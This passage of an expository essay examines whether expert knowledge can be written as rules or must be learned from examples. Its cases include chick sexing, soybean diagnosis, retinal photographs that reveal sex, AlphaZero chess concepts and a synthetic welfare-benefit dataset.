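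The sheet doesn't cover the rare types either. The professionals never misjudged the most common types, and much of their later training dealt with beads whose shape is unclear. One sexer counted 45 types of each sex, and another had heard of over a thousand. The rare types matter because hatcheries demanded high accuracy. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer needed an accuracy of more than 35/36, or about 97.2%, to earn anything. At 89.8%, the instructed novices would have owed the hatchery money. Biederman and Shiffrar think it likely that professionals handle the odd types by matching them to remembered instances. If so, the skill combines one simple rule with a large store of examples, which sexers use rather like a nearest-neighbour classifier when the rule gives no answer.

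Some sexers insist that more than this is going on. Horsey, in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes one professional as saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Horsey suggests that the sexer might recognise the whole pattern in a way that doesn't break down into features, or might use particular features without being aware of it. He prefers the second explanation because of experiments on reading. Fluent readers feel that they take in a word at a glance, but when researchers asked whether a word named a flower, people often said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing.

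Horsey argues by analogy with reading, which is a convenient case because anyone can list the features, the 26 letters. Judging that a bead looks odd might depend on dozens of weak signs that matter only in combination, and a list of these would hardly help a beginner even if someone managed to write it. So Horsey's argument makes it more likely that such judgements rest on features, but it doesn't show that all of those features could be stated.

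Horsey also argues that a minute of instruction works so well because people learn cues unconsciously only if they attend to the right place, and the instruction directs their attention there. On this view, the written rule makes the later examples more informative instead of replacing them.

### Rules from experts and rules from their cases

A sexer's rule was easy to test because it concerned a single feature. Many expert judgements combine several features. For these judgements, researchers have compared rules that people wrote down with rules that a program learned from the same people's decisions.

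The classic comparison is between two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, describes a program that contains both. One set came from plant pathologists' accounts of how they make a diagnosis, and a learning program derived the other from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. Michalski and Chilausky published the original experiment in 1980. According to correspondence that Bloedorn passed on in *Soybean data explanation* (1992), it used 290 training cases and 340 test cases of fifteen diseases, an average of only about nineteen training cases per disease.

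The pathologists' rule for powdery mildew shows how the system scores a plant. Three conditions are significant: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and there is mildew on the upper leaf surface. Two more, low rainfall and a normal or higher temperature, only confirm the diagnosis. The system averages the conditions in each group, then weights the significant group by 0.8 and the confirming group by 0.2. A plant that meets every condition except low rainfall gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The system lists the disease with the highest score as its first choice and any disease within 0.2 of that score as an alternative.

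The pathologists' rules ranked the right disease first in 71.8% of the test cases, and the learned rules did so in 97.6%. The difference was much smaller, 96.9% against 100%, when the right disease only had to be among the diagnoses given. So the pathologists' rules nearly always included the right disease but often failed to rank it above the others.

One of the learned rules suggests a reason. A pathologist would describe purple seed stain by its purple seeds. The program's rule has two branches, and the second does not use colour. It requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. Presumably few of the other diseases in the data affect the seeds but not the leaves. The expert was describing the disease, while the program was selecting features that separated it from the other fourteen. The program's rule is better for that purpose, but might fail if a sixteenth disease appeared.

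However, the 26-point gap doesn't cleanly measure what experts know but can't say. Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out in *Classification Accuracy* that the experts had also given the learning program background knowledge, so it didn't learn from examples alone. The written rules may also have contained mistakes. Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham, whose letters Bloedorn forwarded, found that the expert rule for one root rot required below-normal rainfall, although all ten cases of it in the public copy of the data had above-normal rainfall. She couldn't reproduce the published results for the expert rules from that copy, which differed from the original data. Checking the cases again would have corrected a mistake like a reversed rainfall condition.

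Ben-David and Mandel ran a simpler test that required no background knowledge. They asked business students to grade a hundred imaginary lecturers, each described by four ratings, such as teaching method and attitude to students, and then to write "if … then" rules that would reproduce those grades. Of the 39 students who did the grading, only 14 completed the rules to their satisfaction. Grading took most of them less than twenty minutes, but writing the rules took more than an hour.

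For each of the fourteen students, Ben-David and Mandel trained a neural network on 70% of the grades and tested it on the rest. Every network predicted the held-out grades better than the student's own rules did. The networks were typically off by a little over half a grade on a five-grade scale, and the rules by more than a whole grade. The comparison favours the networks somewhat, because Ben-David and Mandel accepted the first version of the rules, whereas the developers of a real expert system would revise them over a long period.

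The students' rules were evidently poor, but their knowledge may still have been possible to state. The researchers also fitted a regression equation, which essentially multiplies each of the four ratings by a weight and adds the results. It predicted the grades better than the written rules did for thirteen of the fourteen students. Most of these students had therefore been following something close to a simple rule, with only four weights, that they failed to find by introspection.

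### Why a model can outdo the person it copies

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that such a formula can even be more accurate than the person it imitates. Clinical psychologists had used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The formulas often matched those diagnoses better than the clinicians did.

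This is possible even though the formula was derived entirely from the clinician's judgments, because it applies her usual way of weighing the evidence without the day-to-day variation. A clinician who sees the same test scores on two different days may give two different answers because she is tired or has just seen a striking case, whereas the formula always gives the same answer.

To see how much this can help, suppose that each judgement is the formula's value plus an error that has nothing to do with the patient's true condition. The errors make the judgements vary more without making them any more informative. It follows that

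r(formula, truth) = r(judge, truth) / r(judge, formula),

where r is the correlation between two quantities. If the clinician's judgements correlate at 0.4 with the truth and at 0.8 with the formula, the formula correlates with the truth at 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The less consistent the judge, the greater the benefit from replacing her with a model of herself.

The calculation assumes that everything the formula leaves out is noise. But a good clinician may notice that two scores together mean something that neither means alone, and a weighted sum can't represent this. The formula then discards real insight along with the clinician's inconsistency, and it beats the clinician only if the inconsistency did more harm than the insight did good. A more flexible model could keep the insight, but with few examples it would also be more likely to fit the noise.

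A model of this kind also copies the judge's systematic mistakes. If a clinician always gives too much weight to one score, the formula will too. Only an outside record can show that a model improves on the judge, as with the frozen fish that the sushi chef couldn't identify. Goldberg had such a record in the actual diagnoses. The soybean test did not, since its training labels were pathologists' diagnoses, so the 97.6% is best read as agreement with pathologists.

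### Building a classifier for one's own concept

A concept such as "gourmet tuna" has no outside standard, so its owner's judgment is correct by definition. Stretcu and colleagues tested whether ordinary users could transfer such concepts to a classifier by labelling examples. Fourteen volunteers each built one classifier, for concepts ranging from "pie chart" to "healthy dish".

The user first types a few phrases that fit the concept and a few that are close but wrong, such as "seared tuna" and "canned tuna". The system retrieves pictures whose CLIP or ALIGN embeddings are close to these phrases (ALIGN is a Google network similar to CLIP) and asks the user to label a hundred of them. It then uses the labels to train a small classifier network on top of the frozen embedding. In the next step, called active learning, the system chooses which pictures to ask about. From ten million unlabelled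 pictures, it picks a hundred on which the classifier is least certain, gets the user's labels and trains the classifier again. After five rounds, the user has labelled 600 pictures, at under two seconds each, and the whole process has taken 24 minutes on average.

The researchers compared the trained classifier with a zero-shot classifier, which uses only the name of the concept. Their measure combines precision, the share of accepted pictures that belong to the concept, with recall, the share of pictures belonging to the concept that the classifier accepts. After a hundred labels the two classifiers were about equally good. The trained one was at least 3% better after five minutes of the user's time and 16% better after 24 minutes. So the labels conveyed something that the name had not, but it took several hundred of them, many more than few-shot learning usually uses.

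The comparison with paid crowd workers is a more telling test of Polanyi's claim. After labelling, the users wrote instructions for the crowd, including the difficult cases they had met, and supplied positive and negative examples. Three workers labelled each picture, and the majority label was used. The researchers then trained classifiers on the crowd's labels and tested them against the users' labels. On the harder half of the concepts, 600 labels from the user gave a better classifier than 3,000 from the crowd, but the user had no such advantage on the easier half. For "hair coloring", the larger number of crowd labels eventually produced the better classifier.

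Tacit knowledge that the users' instructions failed to convey is probably part of the explanation, but crowd workers with no stake in the concept may also read the instructions carelessly. The concepts were "hard" only in the sense that the zero-shot classifier did badly on them. One of them, "stop sign", had a rule that is simple to write down, since its owner counted only real signs on the road and excluded drawings and posters. The experiment therefore shows that written instructions with examples often fail in practice to reproduce the owner's labels, but not that better instructions would fail too.

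### When the concept changes along the way

People's concepts often change as they label pictures, but active learning assumes that they already know the right answer for each one. Wang and colleagues interviewed five professional content moderators, who had trouble finding the borderline pictures that would help them settle a concept, so Agile Deliberation searches for those pictures.

A person first names a concept, such as "healthy food". The system suggests narrower categories, such as fresh fruit or processed snacks, and the person marks each as inside or outside the concept. A language model then proposes searches for borderline cases, such as sweet fruit juice, and the system groups the pictures it finds. It favours showing groups that have led to many corrections or comments, but still tries groups it has seldom shown. Each batch focuses on a single question, such as how much sugar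 is too much.

Stretcu and colleagues choose pictures differently, asking about the ones where the classifier has low confidence. Wang and colleagues avoid that method because a vision-language model's confidence is often a poor guide to what people find ambiguous. A model can have high confidence about a picture that its user would hesitate over.

After the person labels a batch and comments on it, a language model drafts several revisions of the written definition, and the system keeps the one that best reproduces all the labels so far. This could be a weakness when the concept itself changes, because early labels that the person would now reverse still count in favour of the old definition.

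Nine people with no moderation experience tried the system on one concept. On another, they worked by hand, using an image search engine and editing the definition themselves. The two concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", which covers pictures that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. After about 45 minutes, each person labelled 200 new pictures to test the definition. The table shows the average F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R and equals 1 for a perfect match. The "automatic definition" column gives the results for Modeling Collaborator, in which language models expand the concept without help from its owner.

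| Concept and method | Short description | Automatic definition | Person's final definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, with the system | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, with the system | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The final definitions improved on the short descriptions in three of the four rows, mainly because they were stricter. For "paid to play", precision with the system rose from 0.35 to 0.57 while recall fell from 0.80 to 0.63. This is good evidence that people's concepts differ from the usual meaning of the name, and that a written definition can capture some of the difference.

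The evidence that the system works better than unaided effort is weaker. For "healthy food", the people who worked by hand had a concept so close to the ordinary one that the short description already scored 0.82, which left little room for improvement. For "paid to play", scores rose 11 points with the system and 8 by hand, but with only nine participants, that difference could easily be chance. The benefit to users was clearer. All nine preferred the system, and they reported significantly less effort and stress with it. Working by hand, people tried about seven searches on average and often explored only one kind of ambiguity. One participant complained that "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions".

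Even after 45 minutes of deliberation, owners rejected more than four in ten of the pictures that their "paid to play" definitions accepted. The definitions might be incomplete, the model might misread the pictures, or the owners might be inconsistent. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels would have been a useful comparison. A much higher score from it would suggest that the labels contained something the definitions had missed.

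### The question that labellers answer

When people label cases for someone else's rule, the labels also depend on how the question is put. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that if a dress code bans short skirts, people label outfits differently when asked "Is this skirt short?" than when asked "Does this outfit break the code?"

The researchers invented four codes, one each for clothing at an office or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of online workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if a worker found any of the three. Another group read the code and said directly whether the item broke it, then ticked the features that justified their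 answer. Each code had 2,000 items, and twenty people in each group labelled every item.

People found more violations when asked only about features. The share of workers whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher on average for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The choice of question affected doubtful items most. People gave significantly different answers to the two questions for 63% of the meals whose features they disagreed about.

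Arithmetic might explain part of this. If each of three doubtful features independently gets a yes from 20% of people, then 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, will report at least one of them. But this doesn't explain why the workers who judged violations were also less likely to report the individual features, for eleven of the twelve features in the study. Telling the first group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when someone might suffer from their verdict. Wrongly ruling that a dog has to leave the building, for example, is a more serious mistake than wrongly calling it "large".

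Classifiers trained on the two kinds of labels differed in the same way. Those trained on the feature labels found too many violations when tested against people's direct judgements. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95% of the data.

Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgements as correct because the aim is to automate the decisions people would make. One could object that the written code makes no allowance for the benefit of the doubt, so the workers who judged violations were failing to apply it as written. Which labels are right depends on what the owner of the code wants. A landlord who wants strict enforcement might prefer the feature labels, while a school that wants its teachers' usual leniency should ask about violations. The text of the code doesn't show whether leniency is part of the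 intended rule.

### Choosing between examples and rules

A written rule works better than examples when one visible contrast decides most cases. Besides the chicks, Biederman and Shiffrar describe a set of seven tanks, four from NATO countries and three from the Warsaw Pact. Anyone can sort them after reading that the Warsaw Pact turrets are completely rounded at the rear. Such a sentence is hard to find, and experts may not be the best people to find it. Carlson knew where to look, but two psychologists found the words by comparing the areas he had circled. So when an expert says she can't explain her skill, it is worth having an outsider study her labelled cases before collecting thousands more.

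Examples are the better choice when the definition relies on words such as "elegant" or "healthy", or when the judgement depends on weighing several features. People are poor at reporting how much weight they give each feature, as the lecturer experiment shows, but their decisions reveal it. The labels should come from the person whose concept it is, at least at first. After Stretcu and colleagues had trained a classifier on a user's 600 labels, adding 500 from the crowd improved it, so other people's labels can supplement the owner's even when they can't replace them.

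Many skills call for both rules and examples. For chick sexing, Biederman and Shiffrar recommend supplementing the one-minute rule with an album of the rare types, with the critical features marked. The rule would settle the common cases and show the learner where to look, and the album would cover the exceptions that now take years to encounter. A concept that is still taking shape also needs both, but the examples should come first. The person defining it should go through borderline cases and write down what she decides before labelling in bulk, then check the early labels against the final definition. If the classifier will be used to enforce a rule, the people labelling its examples should know that and answer the same question the classifier will have to answer.

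## Can a classifier see differences that experts cannot?

Only labels that don't depend on the experts' own judgement can show that a classifier does better than they do. A patient's sex is a good label for this because hospitals record it for almost everyone, the record doesn't depend on eye doctors' judgement, and until 2018 eye doctors did not think that a photograph of the retina revealed it.

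The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and a camera can photograph it through the pupil. The photograph shows blood vessels branching across an orange background from the optic disc, a pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Ophthalmologists examine these photographs for signs of disease. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) showed 26 ophthalmologists a hundred pairs of photographs, each with one man's retina and one woman's. The ophthalmologists picked out the man's only 51.6% of the time, and 31 people with no experience of such photographs scored 52.0%.

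### How many photographs does it take?

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported a network with an AUC of 0.97 on this task. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result.

Several groups have since done the task with less data. A team of clinicians used an automated Google tool, without writing any code, on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used a mixed population of patients. *Learning from few examples* (Berk, Ozturan and colleagues, 2022) used the smallest collection in the table, mainly photographs from a Vancouver hospital.

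| Who trained the network | Training photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Munk and colleagues | 135,667 (including those kept for testing) | 0.80 |
| Clinicians with the automated tool | 84,743 | 0.93 |
| Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 | 0.73 |
| Berk and colleagues | 1,746 | 0.72 |

More photographs generally help, but the second and third rows are out of order. Munk and colleagues probably did worse than the clinicians because many of their patients had eye disease, while UK Biobank's volunteers were mostly healthy. A count of photographs can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used 172,170 photographs from only 9,956 people.

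Berk and colleagues call their dataset very small, which is true by the standards of this work. But its 1,746 training photographs, taken from 873 people, included nearly 900 of each sex, more than forty times the twenty per class that is usually the upper limit of few-shot learning. They also started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs and combined the outputs of several trained networks. With all this, they reached 0.72. The theory of Sorscher and colleagues suggests why a handful of photographs would not be enough, since two classes are hard to separate when the distance between their centres is small compared with the variation inside each. Men's and women's retinas seem to be such a case, as the measurements below show.

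### From a heat map to a lesson

Delavari and colleagues wanted to identify the difference so that they could teach it to people. They took a network pretrained on everyday photographs and trained it further on images of healthy eyes. They left out diseased eyes because the network could have used a disease more common in one sex to predict sex. They also mirrored the images of right eyes so that the optic disc was always on the same side.

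They then made two kinds of picture to get ideas about what the network was using. The first was a heat map, which marks the parts of a photograph that contributed most to the network's answer. The marks fell mainly on the optic disc and the blood vessels, but a heat map doesn't show whether a vessel's width, colour or course matters. For the second kind, a program altered photographs to push the network's answer towards "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like vessels, and their optic discs became sharper.

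From these pictures the researchers drew 14 hypotheses they could test by measurement, for instance that men have a larger optic disc and vessels with more branches. They measured all 14 features on 100 new photographs, and nine differed between the sexes in the expected direction. When they measured those nine on another 400 photographs, five differed again. Men's vessels had more branches, more nodes (the points where vessels fork or end) and a greater total length. They also covered more of the upper quarter of the retina on the temple side, and the ring around the optic disc was darker in men.

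The second round was worth doing because some differences shrank sharply. The sexes differed in the number of branches by 1.07 standard deviations on the first 100 photographs, but by only 0.27 on the next 400. The difference in optic disc size fell from 0.71 to 0.12, and that feature dropped off the list. Two of the five remaining features only just passed, with p-values of 0.045 and 0.048 after a correction for testing nine features at once. Some patients contributed more than one photograph, which tends to make p-values too low.

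Finally, the researchers taught the features to both groups. Everyone watched a short illustrated presentation, then practised on 50 pairs with feedback, which took about fifteen minutes in all. On the hundred-pair test, the ophthalmologists now scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%. The ophthalmologists' years of experience with retinas gave them no advantage before or after the lesson.

As with chick sexing, people could learn the distinction in minutes once someone had described it. The ophthalmologists had missed it, but they had little reason to look for it, since doctors don't use the retina to determine a patient's sex.

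### How much of the difference have people learned?

Everyone in the experiment received both the description and the practice, so the scores don't show which of them helped. One can estimate what the description was worth, though. If a feature has a bell-shaped distribution in each sex and the averages lie d standard deviations apart, a person who measured it perfectly would pick the right photograph from a pair with probability

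Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The number of nodes differed the most on the 400 photographs, with d = 0.30, which gives 58%. If the five features were unrelated, one would combine them by adding the squares of their differences and taking the square root. That comes to d = 0.55, or 65%. In fact they overlap a good deal, because a network of vessels with more branches also has more nodes. The participants' 66% is thus about as much as one could hope for from these five features, and perhaps rather more. The practice pairs may have taught people something that the presentation left out, or the test photographs may have shown larger differences than the 400 did.

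People's results on the pairs can also be compared directly with the networks' AUCs, because an AUC is the chance of ranking such a pair correctly. The network of Delavari and colleagues scored 0.73 on Vancouver photographs and 0.66 on photographs from a public collection, so people came close to the network that inspired their lesson. Google's network scored 0.97, much higher than either people or the Delavari network.

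Much of what the larger network uses therefore still has no description. Another attempt to describe it started from clinical knowledge instead of heat maps. According to Delavari and colleagues, Yamashita and colleagues compared about forty measurements, without correcting for the number they tried, and combined the useful ones into a classifier that was right 77.9% of the time. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still called the features behind the prediction elusive. That is too pessimistic about the five confirmed features, but it is a fair description of whatever explains the gap between 0.66 and 0.97.

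It is also uncertain whether the network used those five features, since the measurements show only that men's and women's eyes differ in them. A more direct method is to change one feature in a photograph and see whether the classifier's answer changes. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) did this with an image generator in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They trained the generator to reproduce medical photographs so that a given classifier would answer as it did for the originals. They then searched for the generator's internal settings that most affected the classifier's answer, and changed them one at a time to produce pairs of pictures that differed in a single respect.

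A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists looked at the pairs and proposed explanations. For sex, the method brought out previously unknown differences in the retina. For low haemoglobin, which a classifier predicted from photographs of the outside of the eye, one cue was eye make-up.

### Is it the eye or the camera?

A network that predicts sex from retinal photographs might rely on something with no direct connection to sex, just as eye make-up has no direct connection to haemoglobin. For example, if one clinic treats more men and has a newer camera that tints photographs differently, the tint predicts sex. Testing the network on held-out photographs from the same clinics would not reveal the problem.

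Some common precautions don't rule out cues from the camera or clinic. Delavari and colleagues trained a second network on the same photographs with the labels shuffled, and it did no better than guessing. This is a useful check on the scoring, but shuffling breaks the link between sex and camera as well as the link between sex and eye, so it can't show which one the first network used. Researchers also keep all of a patient's photographs in either the training data or the test data, so that the network isn't tested on a person it was trained on. This doesn't remove a cue shared by all the patients of a clinic.

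The best evidence comes from the clinicians who used the automated tool. UK Biobank had photographed its volunteers with one model of camera, so the camera model could not have been the cue. The clinicians then tested their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which used a different camera. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%, but nearly all of the fall came from the 108 photographs of patients with disease in the fovea, the small central area of sharpest vision. Accuracy was 69.4% for those photographs and 85.4% for the other 144. A network that relied on the original camera should have done worse on eyes without such disease too. The test was small, and both collections were British, but the result makes the camera an unlikely explanation for most of the network's success.

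A network could also use signs of age or disease to tell men from women if the men in a collection were older or sicker. Delavari and colleagues left out diseased eyes and checked that the men and women in their two sets of new photographs did not differ significantly in age. Sharpness could still explain why the men's photographs show more vessels, but only if they were sharper than the women's photographs from the same hospital.

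Each new task needs its own checks. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, used one pretrained retinal network to train simple classifiers on Canon photographs and tested them on Nikon photographs. The twelve tasks did not include predicting sex. For diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, the AUC was 0.940 on the Canon and 0.946 on the Nikon. For haemorrhages, it fell from 0.804 to 0.569. This fall may reflect poorer image quality rather than a learned camera cue, because 18.6% of the Nikon photographs were of inadequate quality, compared with 8.8% of the Canon ones.

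Matching patients gives a more specific answer. In *Shortcut or Overlap*, Sharma (2026) asked why classifiers of eye and chest disease get worse when a program removes the information about age and sex from their embeddings. The classifiers may be guessing that older people are ill. Or disease and ageing may change the image in the same way, so that removing the information about age also removes some of the information about disease. For example, glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc.

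To separate these explanations, Sharma paired each patient who had the disease with a healthy person of similar age, and of the same sex where possible, then trained and tested again. Age can't predict the diagnosis within such pairs, so any remaining loss should come from the image of the disease itself. In one glaucoma collection, where the healthy people were younger than the patients, removing age and sex had lowered AUC by up to 0.09. After matching, it no longer did. In a second collection, one network still had a small loss after matching on age alone, but none after Sharma matched on sex as well. That network had been using sex to help predict glaucoma, which was possible only because sex is visible in the retina.

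The same design would suit the original question. Researchers could pair men and women of the same age, photographed at the same clinic with the same camera, and test whether the network could still tell them apart.

### Race in chest X-rays

In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which doctors can't do. The AUC reached 0.99 on several collections, according to *Visualizing chest X-ray dataset biases using GANs* (2023). Here too the labels don't depend on the experts' judgement, but they record a social category, and people in the same category can differ in their bodies, medical care and hospital equipment.

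*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) summarises the search for the cue. Gichoya and colleagues couldn't isolate it, and found that it was not confined to any one part of the image. Burns and colleagues later found that a program could predict race from the histogram of grey levels alone, which records how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are, so it contains no shapes. Other researchers found that technical settings, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken, contributed a great deal.

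Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tried to describe such differences in words. Their system shows small samples from two sets of X-rays to a vision-language model, which proposes differences between the sets. A second model scores each proposal by how much better it fits one full set than the other, and the best proposals go back for another round. When applied to X-rays from different racial groups, the system pointed to differences in how the images had been acquired, not in anatomy.

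This fits the findings on technical settings, but is weak evidence on its own. On a benchmark of 57 comparisons whose answers radiologists had confirmed, the system's first choice averaged only 47% of the available marks. The system also describes how two sets of images differ, and a classifier may use some other difference that is harder to put into words.

Heart scans gave a clearer result because researchers could remove parts of the image. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024), a network predicted with very high accuracy whether a patient was Black or White from a single magnetic resonance image. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the image, and was low when they cropped the image tightly around the heart. Heat maps highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts. So the heart itself contributed little, but the experiment does not show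 how much of the accuracy came from body fat and how much from artefacts of the scan.

No one has produced a list of features for chest X-rays like the five for the retina, confirmed it on new images and taught it to radiologists. The results on grey levels suggest why this may be difficult. A program can easily measure a slight shift in brightness across a whole image, but a person would find it hard to notice, especially on a screen where the viewer can adjust the contrast. If the signal is a sum of many such shifts, an accurate description of it might still be useless to a person reading the X-ray.

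### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess plans can also be judged without relying on expert opinion, because better plans win more games. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players don't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

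A concept in this work is not a way of sorting pictures but an idea that motivates a plan. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and at each position its network produces a long list of numbers, much like an embedding. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from the same starting point. They looked for a list of weights v that satisfies

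v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ holds the network's numbers along the preferred line, z⁻ holds those along a worse one, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Many lists do this, so they took the one whose weights have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. Such a list tends to have few entries other than zero, which makes it more likely to stand for one idea than for several at once.

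Most of the candidates were useless, and two filters removed them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to a machine. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions where the concept applied, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept passed only if training on its positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

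The second filter tested for novelty by comparing how well the researchers could rebuild v from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and from patterns in games between grandmasters. They dropped the concept if the human games worked as well or better. That removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the candidates.

One of the surviving concepts is to improve one's pieces while provoking a weakness that matters much later. In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where it attacked a knight and tempted Black to chase the bishop away with a pawn, and then retreated to the natural square. The seemingly harmless pawn move weakens the shelter of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice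 loses without the pawn move.

The grandmasters got no description of the concepts and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. In few-shot learning terms, the four puzzles with solutions were the support set for each concept, and the new puzzles were the queries.

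| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more rises would occur about one time in twenty. The result is encouraging but far from secure with so few players, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

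The larger problem is that the study had no comparison group. The early version of AlphaZero had to learn more from the concept's positions than from random ones, but no grandmaster studied random ones. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a player might simply start to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely search for unusual ideas. A second group of grandmasters, given AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, would have shown whether this happened.

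The scoring may also have hidden some of the learning. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. In an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that players in the final phase often mentioned this move in their comments but then chose another. They suggest that the players had understood the idea but fell back on more familiar strategies.

There is broader evidence that people learn from game programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved after programs overtook them, partly by giving up traditional strategies. Those players had years to study whatever they liked, so their progress doesn't depend on anyone having extracted a concept. But their improvement makes it more plausible that the grandmasters' gains were real.

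*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) uses the chess experiment as an example of concepts that are alien to people but learnable, and argues that people will need new words for such concepts. The grandmasters managed without new words, but they brought a lifetime of chess experience to each set of four puzzles. Ophthalmologists also had long experience with retinas, yet they still needed someone to tell them to look at the vessels.

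## How can an accurate classifier follow the wrong rule?

Nobody has a full description of how men's and women's retinas differ, so nobody can say how much of the difference a network has learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a task. They write the rule themselves, generate labelled cases from it, train a classifier on those cases and compare the learned rule with the true one. *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) defends this approach by arguing that, when nobody knows the true relationships in the data, a high accuracy score can't reveal which of them the classifier missed.

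### A benefit with six conditions

The dataset they used comes from Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, who invented a welfare benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. A claimant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

1. She is at least 60, or he is at least 65.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
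4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than 3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of which qualified. The other 1,200 were split into six groups of 200. Every case in a group failed the same condition and had random values for everything else. Twelve facts about each claimant mattered, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones to see whether they would confuse the learner. He trained three small neural networks, with one, two and three layers of units between input and output. On 2,000 new cases made in the same way, they scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%.

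He then gave the networks claimants who met every condition except possibly the one about age, and varied the age from 0 to 100. The output should have switched from "no" to "yes" at 60 for women and 65 for men. Two of the networks output "yes" at every age, so they would have approved a pension benefit for a child. The third responded somewhat to age, but it accepted people who were far too young, and its thresholds for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. All three networks ignored the condition about distance.

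### Why it costs so little to ignore a condition

Bench-Capon explained the high scores with simple arithmetic. A learner that knows four of the six conditions could assume that every claimant meets the other two, age and distance. It would still classify all the qualifying claims correctly, along with the 800 designed to fail one of the four known conditions. The remaining 400 claims were designed to fail on age or distance, but their other values are random, so most also fail a condition the learner knows. If each known condition fails half the time, the first rules out 200 of the 400, the second 100 of the rest, the third 50 and the fourth 25. The learner wrongly accepts only 25 of the 2,400 claims, so its accuracy is about 99%.

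The assumption that each condition fails half the time favours the networks. In a later version of the dataset, capital ranges from 0 to 10,000, and a random claimant passes that condition only 30% of the time. If each of the five contributions is paid with probability 0.5, the chance of having paid at least four is 6/32, or about 19%. A random claimant therefore passes all four known conditions with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.19, or about 1.4%. On these figures, only five or six of the 400 claims would pass all four, and a learner that ignored age and distance would score 99.8%. The networks' 99% is consistent with ignoring two conditions and being somewhat unreliable on the other four.

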